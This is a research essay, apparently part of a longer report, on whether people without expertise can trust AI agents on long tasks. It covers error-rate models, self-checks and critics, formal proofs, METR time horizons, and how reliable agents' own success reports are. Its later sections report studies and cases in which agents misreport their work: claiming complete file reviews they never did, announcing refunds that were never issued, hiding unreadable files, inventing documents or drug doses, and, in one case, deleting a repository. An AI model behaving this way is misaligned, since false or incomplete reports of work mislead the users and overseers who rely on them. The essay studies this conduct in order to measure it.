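Others expect checking by AI to spread widely. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with checklists on which AI models certify that the facts are accurate and the logic holds. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois, a company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software, argues that Claude Code "points to a world where experts aren’t necessary", although the expert who wrote it still had to guide the agent like a project manager. By contrast, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*,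 conclude that coding agents are only as reliable as the checks they can access.

### Adding self-checks to the model

In a self-check, an agent tests or reviews its own work for errors. Suppose self-checks catch and repair a share s of the agent's errors. An error then survives only if both the self-check and the operator miss it, so the chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − s)(1 − d))^T. As before, e is the error rate per step, d is the operator's catch rate and T is the number of steps.

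With the same 2% error rate and the same catch rates (10% for the novice and 80% for the expert), self-checks that catch 80% of errors change the chances of success as follows:

| Steps | Novice, no self-checks | Novice, with self-checks | Expert, no self-checks | Expert, with self-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 83.5% | 82% | 96% |
| 200 | 3% | 49% | 45% | 85% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 3% | 2% | 45% |

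At 50 steps, the novice with self-checks does slightly better than an expert without them. At 200 steps, self-checks raise the novice's chance of success from 3% to about 50%, which is a large increase in risk if the task is harmful. But at 1,000 steps with self-checks, the novice's chance is 3% and the expert's is 45%, the same as at 200 steps without them.

An operator now succeeds half the time on tasks of about ln 2 / (e(1 − s)(1 − d)) steps, which is 192 for the novice and 866 for the expert. Both lengths are five times what they were before, and their ratio stays at 4.5 because the factor (1 − s) cancels. If self-checks caught 99% of errors, the lengths would rise to about 3,850 steps for the novice and 17,300 for the expert, and few tasks would be long enough to reach those limits.

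This result depends on the self-checks and the operator missing errors independently. If the self-checks instead catch exactly the 80% of errors that the expert would have caught, including any that the novice would have noticed, neither operator catches any more. Both then complete the 50-step task 82% of the time. At the other extreme, the self-checks might catch every error the expert would have missed, plus three quarters of the rest. The expert would then catch all the remaining errors and always complete the task, while the novice would still complete it 83.5% of the time.

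So it matters a lot which errors remain after the self-checks. An agent that has misunderstood a request will probably write tests based on the same misunderstanding. The agent that invented a "left the company" label for the designer could have kept testing its code without finding anything wrong with the label, but a data scientist would have questioned it at once. If most of the remaining errors are of this kind, the expert keeps an advantage.

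### Checks that rest on something outside the agent

An agent can check its work against something outside itself, such as an existing set of tests, a measurement or a proof checker (a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules). It can also reread the work and judge it. The work can fail an outside check however confident the agent is, and a novice can often read the result.

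Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an ambitious use of outside checks, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. No person could read that much, but a proof checker can verify the proofs without anyone reading them.

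The guarantee is narrower than a novice might assume from the word "proved". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 specified ways into the libraries, inputs under 64 MB and a mathematical model of one type of computer. Within those bounds, the program will exit normally without a crash or memory error, but it could still give wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers faults of that sort, in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave. These faults rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's website that lets customers use the same voucher twice may run for years without crashing.

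Somebody therefore has to check that the agent proved the right property. For the 123 libraries, people had done much of this work beforehand. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report on the project (2026), the properties came from automatically converting existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Almost everybody wants a program not to crash, and engineers had already decided which parts of each library to test this way.

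Anthropic's agents had similar help when they produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, a separate tool confirmed that the statement they proved matched the one already in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. A novice with a new problem has no trusted statement to compare with the one the agents prove.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specification, deciding exactly what to prove and under what assumptions. They work for a verification firm, so they have an interest in experts remaining necessary, but they also welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is also optimistic about the technology, but does not feel confident in a system merely because someone has formally verified it. Even a correct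 proof of the right property does not cover whatever the program runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes testing a verified program and finding a memory fault in the software that the proof system runs on.

Agents may learn to write the specifications as well. ScienceToStartup, summarising a May 2026 study, reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark, and that 81.3% also passed the benchmark's own scoring. This is good evidence that an agent can turn a clear problem into a formal statement. This ability helps less when the operator has described the wrong problem or doesn't know which properties matter.

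Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, shows what an expert can add before the agents begin. Sumner, who had written the first version himself in a year in a programming language called Zig, describes the project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026). In May 2026 he used Claude to translate the roughly 535,000 lines of Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days. According to *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian summary of the project, one agent wrote code, two looked for errors and another applied the fixes. The new version passed the entire old test suite on six platforms before the team adopted it.

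Sumner knew which memory errors kept recurring in Bun and moved to a language whose compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects some of those errors. The agents therefore had two outside checks, the compiler and the old tests. The team later learned of 19 regressions the tests had missed, where something that worked in the old version no longer did. It says it has fixed them.

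Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, criticised the rewrite in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), he argued that if the tests were thorough enough to justify trusting a million lines of unreviewed code, they should have caught the bugs in the old version. His point about the tests is fair, though it overlooks the compiler. Passing the tests also did not make the new version ready for general release. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted more than three months since the last stable release, although Anthropic was already using the Rust version in Claude Code.

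A novice could use some of Sumner's expertise, because Bun's code and tests are public and anybody could have agents work against the same test suite. But a novice would struggle to judge whether the tests covered enough, or to put together an equally good suite for a program that does not exist yet.

### When agents rely on their own judgment

Cuadron and Gupta tested how coding agents perform without an outside check. They turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, and gave every chain to ten agents, one request at a time. An agent could run any tests it chose, and submitted its work when it judged the request complete. Hidden tests written by the projects' own developers then graded the work, but the agent never saw the result.

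The agents finished 51% of the chains on average. They usually submitted work because their own tests had passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in engineering simulations, where some agents passed their own checks but failed the independent evaluation.

Using agents as reviewers did not solve the problem. When Cuadron and Gupta asked the ten models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. The test was hard because all the wrong code contained mistakes that its author had missed. A reviewer faces the same difficulty in real use, since the agent will already have removed the errors it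 could find.

Agents can also miss visible failures. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents control robots in 30 tasks, such as folding a T-shirt or building a toy house from a picture. Each agent had to decide when it had finished. Claude Code claimed that the task was complete at the end of 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did so in 70.9% of its failed episodes.

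For 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a fresh AI judge only the final images that the agent had already received. The judge identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex and the judge ran on the same underlying model, so that model could often detect the failure when asked to check. Usually, the agents had reported success without looking at the scene again. A person with no knowledge of robotics could probably have spotted many of these failures too.

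Bai and colleagues then added automatic checks on single actions, such as whether the robot had really gripped an object. When the system reported failed actions to the agent, the share of failed episodes in which the agent claimed to have completed the task fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. When the system also retried those actions automatically, the share fell to 75%. These numbers are too small to establish steady progress, since each version had only 60 episodes and the percentages stand for 14 of 16 failures, 13 of 16 and 15 of 20.

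The success rate was 73.3% both without the checks and with reports alone, and 66.7% with retries. The version with retries also made one more false claim than the version without checks. Only 2 of 32 attempted corrections recovered a failed grasp, and a robot can still build the wrong house even if it grips every block properly. The samples are too small to show that retrying did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

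### Whether a second look raises success

Any novice can ask an agent to check its work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such requests help and compared them with more elaborate checks. The study tried 17 checking designs with seven AI models on tasks from two coding benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, and SWE-bench Verified, where they fix problems in real software. Without the added checks, the models solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and about 71% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

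| Added check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify, in the user's request | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| The same instruction, in the system's standing instructions | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Agent has to recheck its work at the end (eight designs) | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Separate AI critic reviews the work (four designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The method in the first row is the closest to what a novice would do unaided, and it achieved almost nothing. The separate critic, a fairly cheap model that had taken no part in the work, did best. It could run its own tests but not alter anything. In one task, an agent had translated an old business program, and the translation had passed the agent's own checks. The critic tried a calculation that went below zero and found that the translation included a minus sign the original format would have left out. The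 agent then fixed the fault. A novice would not need to understand any of this if the software company had built the critic into its product.

More checking sometimes made results worse. One agent that was told to verify its work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, did not restore everything, and so failed the task. The same model had passed without that instruction.

The formula gives a rough estimate of s in these experiments. With no operator, the logarithm of the success rate is nearly proportional to 1 − s, so dividing the logarithm with review by the logarithm without it estimates 1 − s. The best critic design raised success on Terminal-Bench from 55.1% to 64.6%, and ln 0.646 / ln 0.551 is about 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, success rose from 70.9% to 77.5%, which gives 0.74. The critics therefore added an s of about 27%, on top of whatever checking the agents already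 did. In the 50-step example, self-checks of that quality would raise the novice's success rate from 40% to 52%, far below the 83.5% that an s of 80% would give.

Other results are less encouraging. *Adversarial Review* (2026) found that agents passed 77% of a set of programming problems with one reviewer and 75% with two, neither a real improvement over having no reviewer. It suggests using reviewers that differ from one another instead of adding more. An experiment cited in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) gives some support for this, because a different model and a fresh copy of the same model caught partly different errors.

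Critics helped in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, whereas reviewers did badly in those by Cuadron and Gupta. This is probably because a critic can be useful without being a reliable judge. The critic in the translation task produced a specific failing case, which the agent could run itself. An agent can do much less with a bare verdict from a reviewer who is right 53% of the time.

Evidence on whether newer models gain more from review is thin and shows no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues tested four critic designs on two versions of one model, Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max. From the older version to the newer one, the average gain from adding a critic fell from about 15 points to about 10 on Terminal-Bench but rose from about 1 point to about 4 on SWE-bench Verified.

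Agents seem to be getting better at repairs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) reported that agents often failed to correct themselves after an error. Cuadron and Gupta later tested three Claude models released over four months. They measured how many newly failing tests each agent repaired during the next request, both without feedback and after a single message that verification had failed.

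| Model | Released in 2026 | Chains completed | Failures repaired with no feedback | Failures repaired after one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 39% | 22% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 62% | 26% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 67% | 30% | 60% |

Repairs after a message rose by 24 points, but repairs without one rose by only 8. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the newer GPT-6 Astra both repaired about 12% of failures with no feedback, while repairs after a message rose from 31% to 39%. So these agents improved much more at fixing faults they were told about than at finding faults themselves.

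This gives a novice a useful role, because the message did not say what was wrong or where, so writing it took no expertise. Sending it after every failed request raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. An occasional false alarm did little damage. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left it working. But the damage added up over 20 requests. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 percentage points, whereas rejecting every other one erased most of the gain from the messages. A novice can complain only about visible faults, but the messages in the experiment came from hidden tests that detected faults no casual user would see.

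## Whether errors accumulate as the simple model says

The worked example assumed that every step of a task has the same chance of an error, whatever came before. This assumption comes from Ord's 2025 half-life analysis, which treats an agent's risk of failing like a radioactive atom's risk of decaying, so an agent that has lasted an hour is no safer in the next minute. Ord used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. A constant risk fits the averages fairly well, but averages can hide departures from it, and agents could depart from it in at least three ways that matter to a novice.

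Minor errors may make serious ones more likely. An agent that copies a wrong figure into its notes will keep using it, so the risk rises as the task goes on. An agent may also notice an error and fix it. Or most of the risk may come from rare mistakes that the agent can't recover from, such as misreading the request at the start.

The table uses invented numbers to show how these possibilities would change the chance of success. The climbing risk starts at 1% per step and grows by 0.04 percentage points with each step. The agent that recovers makes errors at 2% of steps but repairs three out of four. With rare wrong turns, one run in five fails from the start and the others face a risk of 0.1% per step.

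| Steps | Constant 2% risk | Climbing risk | Recovery | Rare wrong turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 36% | 78% | 76% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 61% | 72% |
| 200 | 2% | Almost 0% | 37% | 65% |

Success at 50 steps doesn't show whether the risk of error is rising or constant, or whether an agent recovers from wrong turns or rarely takes them. The differences appear only on longer tasks, so a useful test has to measure success at several lengths. Recovery also produces the same kind of curve as a constant risk, except that it declines more slowly, so a curve of that shape doesn't show that an agent never repairs its mistakes.

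### Long tasks often go better than predicted

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran such a test on ten models that anyone can download. Their 396 tasks covered software, web research and document processing, and each model tried each task three times in the standard setup. Average success was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 59.8% on those of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on those of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer ones. Success levelled off on the longest tasks, whereas a constant risk per minute would have kept pushing it down.

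Khanal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent. The model Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If a long task (30 minutes to two hours) amounts to four short ones in a row, independent errors would give a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33.0%, on long tasks. Its actual rate was 22.2%. They attribute the shortfall to errors that persist because an agent tends to stick to a wrong hypothesis.

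This example is an exception. On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than the same rule predicts. Mistral Small, for instance, succeeded on 62.6%, compared with a prediction of about 30%. Tasks of 5 to 30 minutes give more support to the idea that errors persist, since six of the ten models did worse than predicted on them. The predictions also depend heavily on treating a long task as four short tasks in a row. A 30-minute task is at least six times as long as a task of five minutes or less, and with six short tasks in a row the rule would predict only 19% for Qwen3 30B, which did better than that.

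The assumption of a constant risk of failure per minute fits the strongest models worst. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks and 79.8% of those over two hours. The longer tasks took at least 24 times as long, so a constant risk would have cut its success rate on them to about 17% or less.

Part of the explanation is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. On a score that gives partial credit, document processing fell from 0.74 on the shortest tasks to 0.71 on the longest, while software fell from 0.90 to 0.44. So a novice who knows how long a job would take a person still doesn't know how risky it is to delegate.

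METR's data show a similar irregularity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a model that succeeds on 90% of 3-minute tasks would succeed on only 35% of 30-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises again with each doubling of length.

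### Why another study found a collapse

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) reached a much bleaker result from 10,664 runs of nine models on artificial tasks whose length could be set exactly. In one task, the agent tracks account balances through a list of transactions, and in another it applies a series of edits to a short text. The most agent-like task is following a hidden chain, where the agent has to look up each link to learn where the next one is.

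The curve shape that a constant risk per step would produce fitted better than two others for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On the hidden chain, seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, but no model succeeded more than 33% of the time with 16.

Several models' success rates fell even faster on the chain than a constant risk of error per link would imply. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links but only 13% with 16, when a constant risk would imply about 76%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 67% to zero, instead of to the expected 45%. Each of these figures probably rests on only about 15 attempts. But in Mittal's pooled data on long runs, accuracy per step also fell, from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered once they had made a mistake.

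Mittal also projects these results onto well-known benchmarks, but the projections are best ignored. They give a 42% success rate at eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old or small by current standards. But their age cannot explain the whole disagreement with Khanal and colleagues, because both studies tested DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek V3 got through 16 links only 27% of the time, yet completed about 80% of the tasks that take people more than two hours.

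The more likely reason is that the tasks differ in how easily an agent can recover from errors. One wrong edit to Mittal's short text spoils every later edit, and nothing in the task reveals the error. In a software project, the agent can run a test, read the error message and reopen the file. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in what agents can finish mainly to greater reliability and adapting better to mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and tool use. If that is right, the constant-risk formula is most trustworthy for work that gives the agent no feedback, which is also the work novices have most trouble judging.

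Mittal found that each doubling of a task's length cut an agent's odds of success by about a third when it had the full history to read, and by half when the history was shortened. A novice, or a company trying to save money, might therefore make the agent worse at long tasks by shortening the history in the hope of helping.

### Rare wrong turns and where they begin

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and called independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They found departures from that model in both directions, and no general theory that predicts which to expect. In their account, runs often either go well or derail completely.

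Vending-Bench, a 2025 test, has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business over a very long period. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then fell into a loop and rarely got out. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the model's working memory filling up.

Better models are not necessarily less prone to this problem. Khanal and colleagues looked for "meltdowns", which they detected from sudden disorder in the agent's choice of tools. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while no other model exceeded 4%. These two were also among the most successful models on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies, which usually succeed but sometimes end in a meltdown.

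In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate, the fault typically entered early, 18% of the way through, or around step nine of a 50-step task. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the faults and fabrications for 26%. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found, in more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude models, that bad planning and forgotten constraints came to dominate the failures as tasks got longer.

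An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the old plan, so the problem came back in another form. Returning the agent to the moment before the mistake would have been enough to save 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the mistake.

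The annotator also judged which safeguards could have reached the error:

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Goal, limits and acceptance criteria fixed before the start | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the actual files or web pages | 43% |
| Rule that stops a stalled run | 40% |
| Human review | 33% |

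Nobody reran the tasks with these safeguards in place, so the shares are informed guesses. But they suggest that having an ordinary person read along is not the most promising remedy, even if that person is not a novice. A novice can easily tell an agent to stop after an hour without progress. Setting acceptance criteria is harder, because it requires knowing what a good result looks like.

### What METR's time horizons mean for someone who cannot check

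METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve to an agent's success on tasks of different lengths, then finding the task lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%. The gap between the two can be large. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR figures in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong.

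If the risk of failure were constant, the 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. That would give GPT-5 about 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. The difference is probably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 also can't do some short tasks, so an operator has to keep to very short ones for it to succeed on four out of five.

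Agents have since progressed to much longer tasks. In early March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR had nearly run out of tasks that were hard enough for the model. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

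METR responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers the abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

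METR finds very similar trends in the 50% and 80% time horizons, so both grow, but the ratio between them need not shrink. If Opus 4.6 had the same ratio as GPT-5, its 80% horizon would be a little over two hours. Suppose an operator gives it ten separate 12-hour tasks and five come back wrong. An expert can find those five and have them redone, but a novice can't tell which they are. If the novice kept to two-hour tasks, about two of the ten results would still be wrong.

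Someone who needs 99 good results out of 100 would have to keep to far shorter tasks. Under Ord's assumption of constant risk, the 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about ten minutes. METR does not publish horizons at that level, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short. The 50% figure is therefore a fair guide for an operator who can recognise success and try again, but a novice can learn little from it about what is safe to accept unchecked.

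The exact time horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the pace of growth barely depends on how the human timings are treated, but that a systematic error in those timings could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Ordinary work may also be much harder than METR's original tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

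Figures from inside AI companies are consistent with this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long as the 80% horizons on OpenAI's and Google's internal work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including those two, real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

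### Open collapse and quiet error

None of these experiments put a novice in charge, so what they imply for novices is an inference. When an agent loops for hours or stops without an answer, anyone can see that it has failed, and the operator can restart it. If it makes one subtly wrong choice early and works competently from there, the novice receives something that looks finished. A success rate counts each case as one failure, but a novice would try again only when the failure is visible.

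Quiet failures, in which a run ends with a wrong answer rather than none, may well be the more common kind. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 72 ended with a wrong result and 23 with no answer. A run that crashes can also appear to have produced an answer. In one collection of 58 runs, a content filter cut off the coordinating agent in 26, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

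The agent's success rate can therefore improve faster than the accuracy of the results the novice accepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds in 60% of runs, fails visibly in 20% and fails without the novice noticing in 20%. If the novice restarts after every visible failure and each new run has the same chances, 25% of the results the novice accepts will be wrong. Now suppose a better agent succeeds in 80% of runs, fails visibly in 2% and fails unnoticed in 18%. The failure rate has halved, from 40% to 20%, but the share of accepted results that are wrong has fallen only from 25% to about 18%.

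## Whether an agent's report of success can be trusted

A novice restarts an agent only if the failure is visible, and on many tasks the novice's only evidence is the agent's own report. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone gave Claude Code 80 files and asked it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11 of them.

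Overclaiming means reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. In false success, the fault is in the result. The agent that built the designer's attrition model may have done everything it described, but the model was still useless. An agent may also claim to have run tests it never ran and still deliver working software. An agent can also mislead without making a false statement. If it reviews half the files, lists ten problems and doesn't say that it skipped the other half, its report has an undisclosed gap.

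To find an overclaim or an undisclosed gap, a supervisor only has to compare the agent's report with the record of what it did. For example, counting the files the agent opened takes patience and some idea of where to look, but no knowledge of what the files are about. Finding a false success requires judging the result itself, which may take expertise.

### What a success report is worth

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, always reports success when it succeeds, and reports success in a fraction f of its failures. The chance that a success report is true is then p / (p + (1 − p)f).

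The unsupervised agent in the worked example completes a 50-step task 36% of the time. If it reports 80% of its failures as successes, 100 runs produce 36 true success reports and about 51 false ones, so a success report is true 41% of the time. If it misreports only 20% of its failures, there are about 13 false reports, and a success report is true 74% of the time. The table adds the same agent's results on shorter and longer tasks.

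| Steps | Agent's success rate | Success report is true, if f = 80% | Success report is true, if f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 85% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 41% | 74% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 2% | 8% |

A success report multiplies the odds of success by 1/f, which is 1.25 if f is 80% and 5 if f is 20%. An agent that reports success whatever happens has an f of 100%, so its reports carry no information.

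This weakens the case for retrying when the novice can't see the outcome. Five independent attempts at the 50-step task include at least one success 89% of the time. But if f is 80%, a novice who stops at the first report of success gets a good result only 41% of the time, hardly more often than with a single attempt.

### Reviews that skip files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test built to find out how common cases like Russell's are. It has five file-review tasks: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three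 code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. Every task was feasible, since the files fitted within the amount of text each model can handle at once and no tools were broken. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

An agent counted as having "touched" a file if a single line unique to that file appeared in the output of its tools, so a keyword search that returned one line was enough. Even by this lenient definition, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. An AI judge then compared each report with the list of untouched files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, which makes 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

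| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: gap admitted | Incomplete runs: gap not disclosed | Incomplete runs: complete review falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
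| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Undisclosed gaps are worth counting separately from explicit false claims because Grok-4.6 seldom made such claims, but when its reports mentioned no gap, it had usually not covered everything. Across all 12 models, 988 reports mentioned no gap, and only 366 of them (37%) came from runs that had touched every file.

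Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the material, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their operators had a warning. The agents missed defects mainly because they had not read the relevant lines. When all the lines needed to identify a defect had appeared in an agent's tool output, the agent reported the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% otherwise.

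In a separate experiment on six Claude and GPT models, requiring the agent to divide its work among subagents (further agents that each take a part) increased the number of complete reviews. But when a review remained incomplete, the report failed to disclose the gap in 83–100% of runs, depending on the model. The more capable models in each family were no more likely to disclose incomplete work than the others.

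These rates come from demanding reviews, so they do not describe agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

### Failures that agents present as successes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with what had changed in the system. In its main dataset, eight models held 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations and failed in 1,730 of them. In a typical false success, an airline agent says it has issued a refund, but the database has no record of one. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. The share also varied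 between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani also analysed coding agents that operate personal apps such as email and shopping. When these agents failed a task and reported an outcome, they reported success 75.8% of the time. The agents used old models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. The figure excludes runs that stopped without reporting an outcome, as well as two agent designs that reported success every time they finished, whether or not they had succeeded.

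When an agent rarely fails, most of its success reports can be true even if it reports many of its failures as successes. The customer-service agents succeeded 82% of the time. If they reported all of these successes, about 93% of their success reports were true, or 89% if every ambiguous closing message also counts as a false success. The same rate of misreporting would make success reports much less reliable on tasks that the agents usually fail.

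In the telecom tests, the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem was gone. If the agent reported a repair that had not worked, the customer could contradict it, and the agent could try again or admit failure. A novice can do the same when the outcome is visible. Most people can tell whether their phone is working again, but not whether an airline's database contains their refund.

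Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. The labelling method could also have contributed to the difference. Advani identified false successes by searching closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or a refund amount, which may be more common in airline and retail conversations than in troubleshooting. But wording is unlikely to account for the whole difference, since human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures.

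Agents also conceal failures when something prevents them from doing the task. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with built-in obstacles, such as a file that would not open. In an average of 62.5% of runs, the models answered without mentioning the unreadable file or any other source for the answer. In one medical task, an agent logged that it had found no dose for a drug, then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. When agents had to download a document that didn't exist, they wrote a fake one and presented it as genuine in 45% of runs.

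An operator without expertise can partly reduce this concealment. When Guo and colleagues told three of the models not to guess and to report any problem, concealment fell from 64–83% of runs to 25–50%. The three models also concealed the problem less often when they didn't have to answer in a fixed format such as multiple choice, in 48–73% of runs compared with 88–95%. A novice who asks for a simple yes or no may therefore make an honest answer less likely.

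### Reports in real coding work

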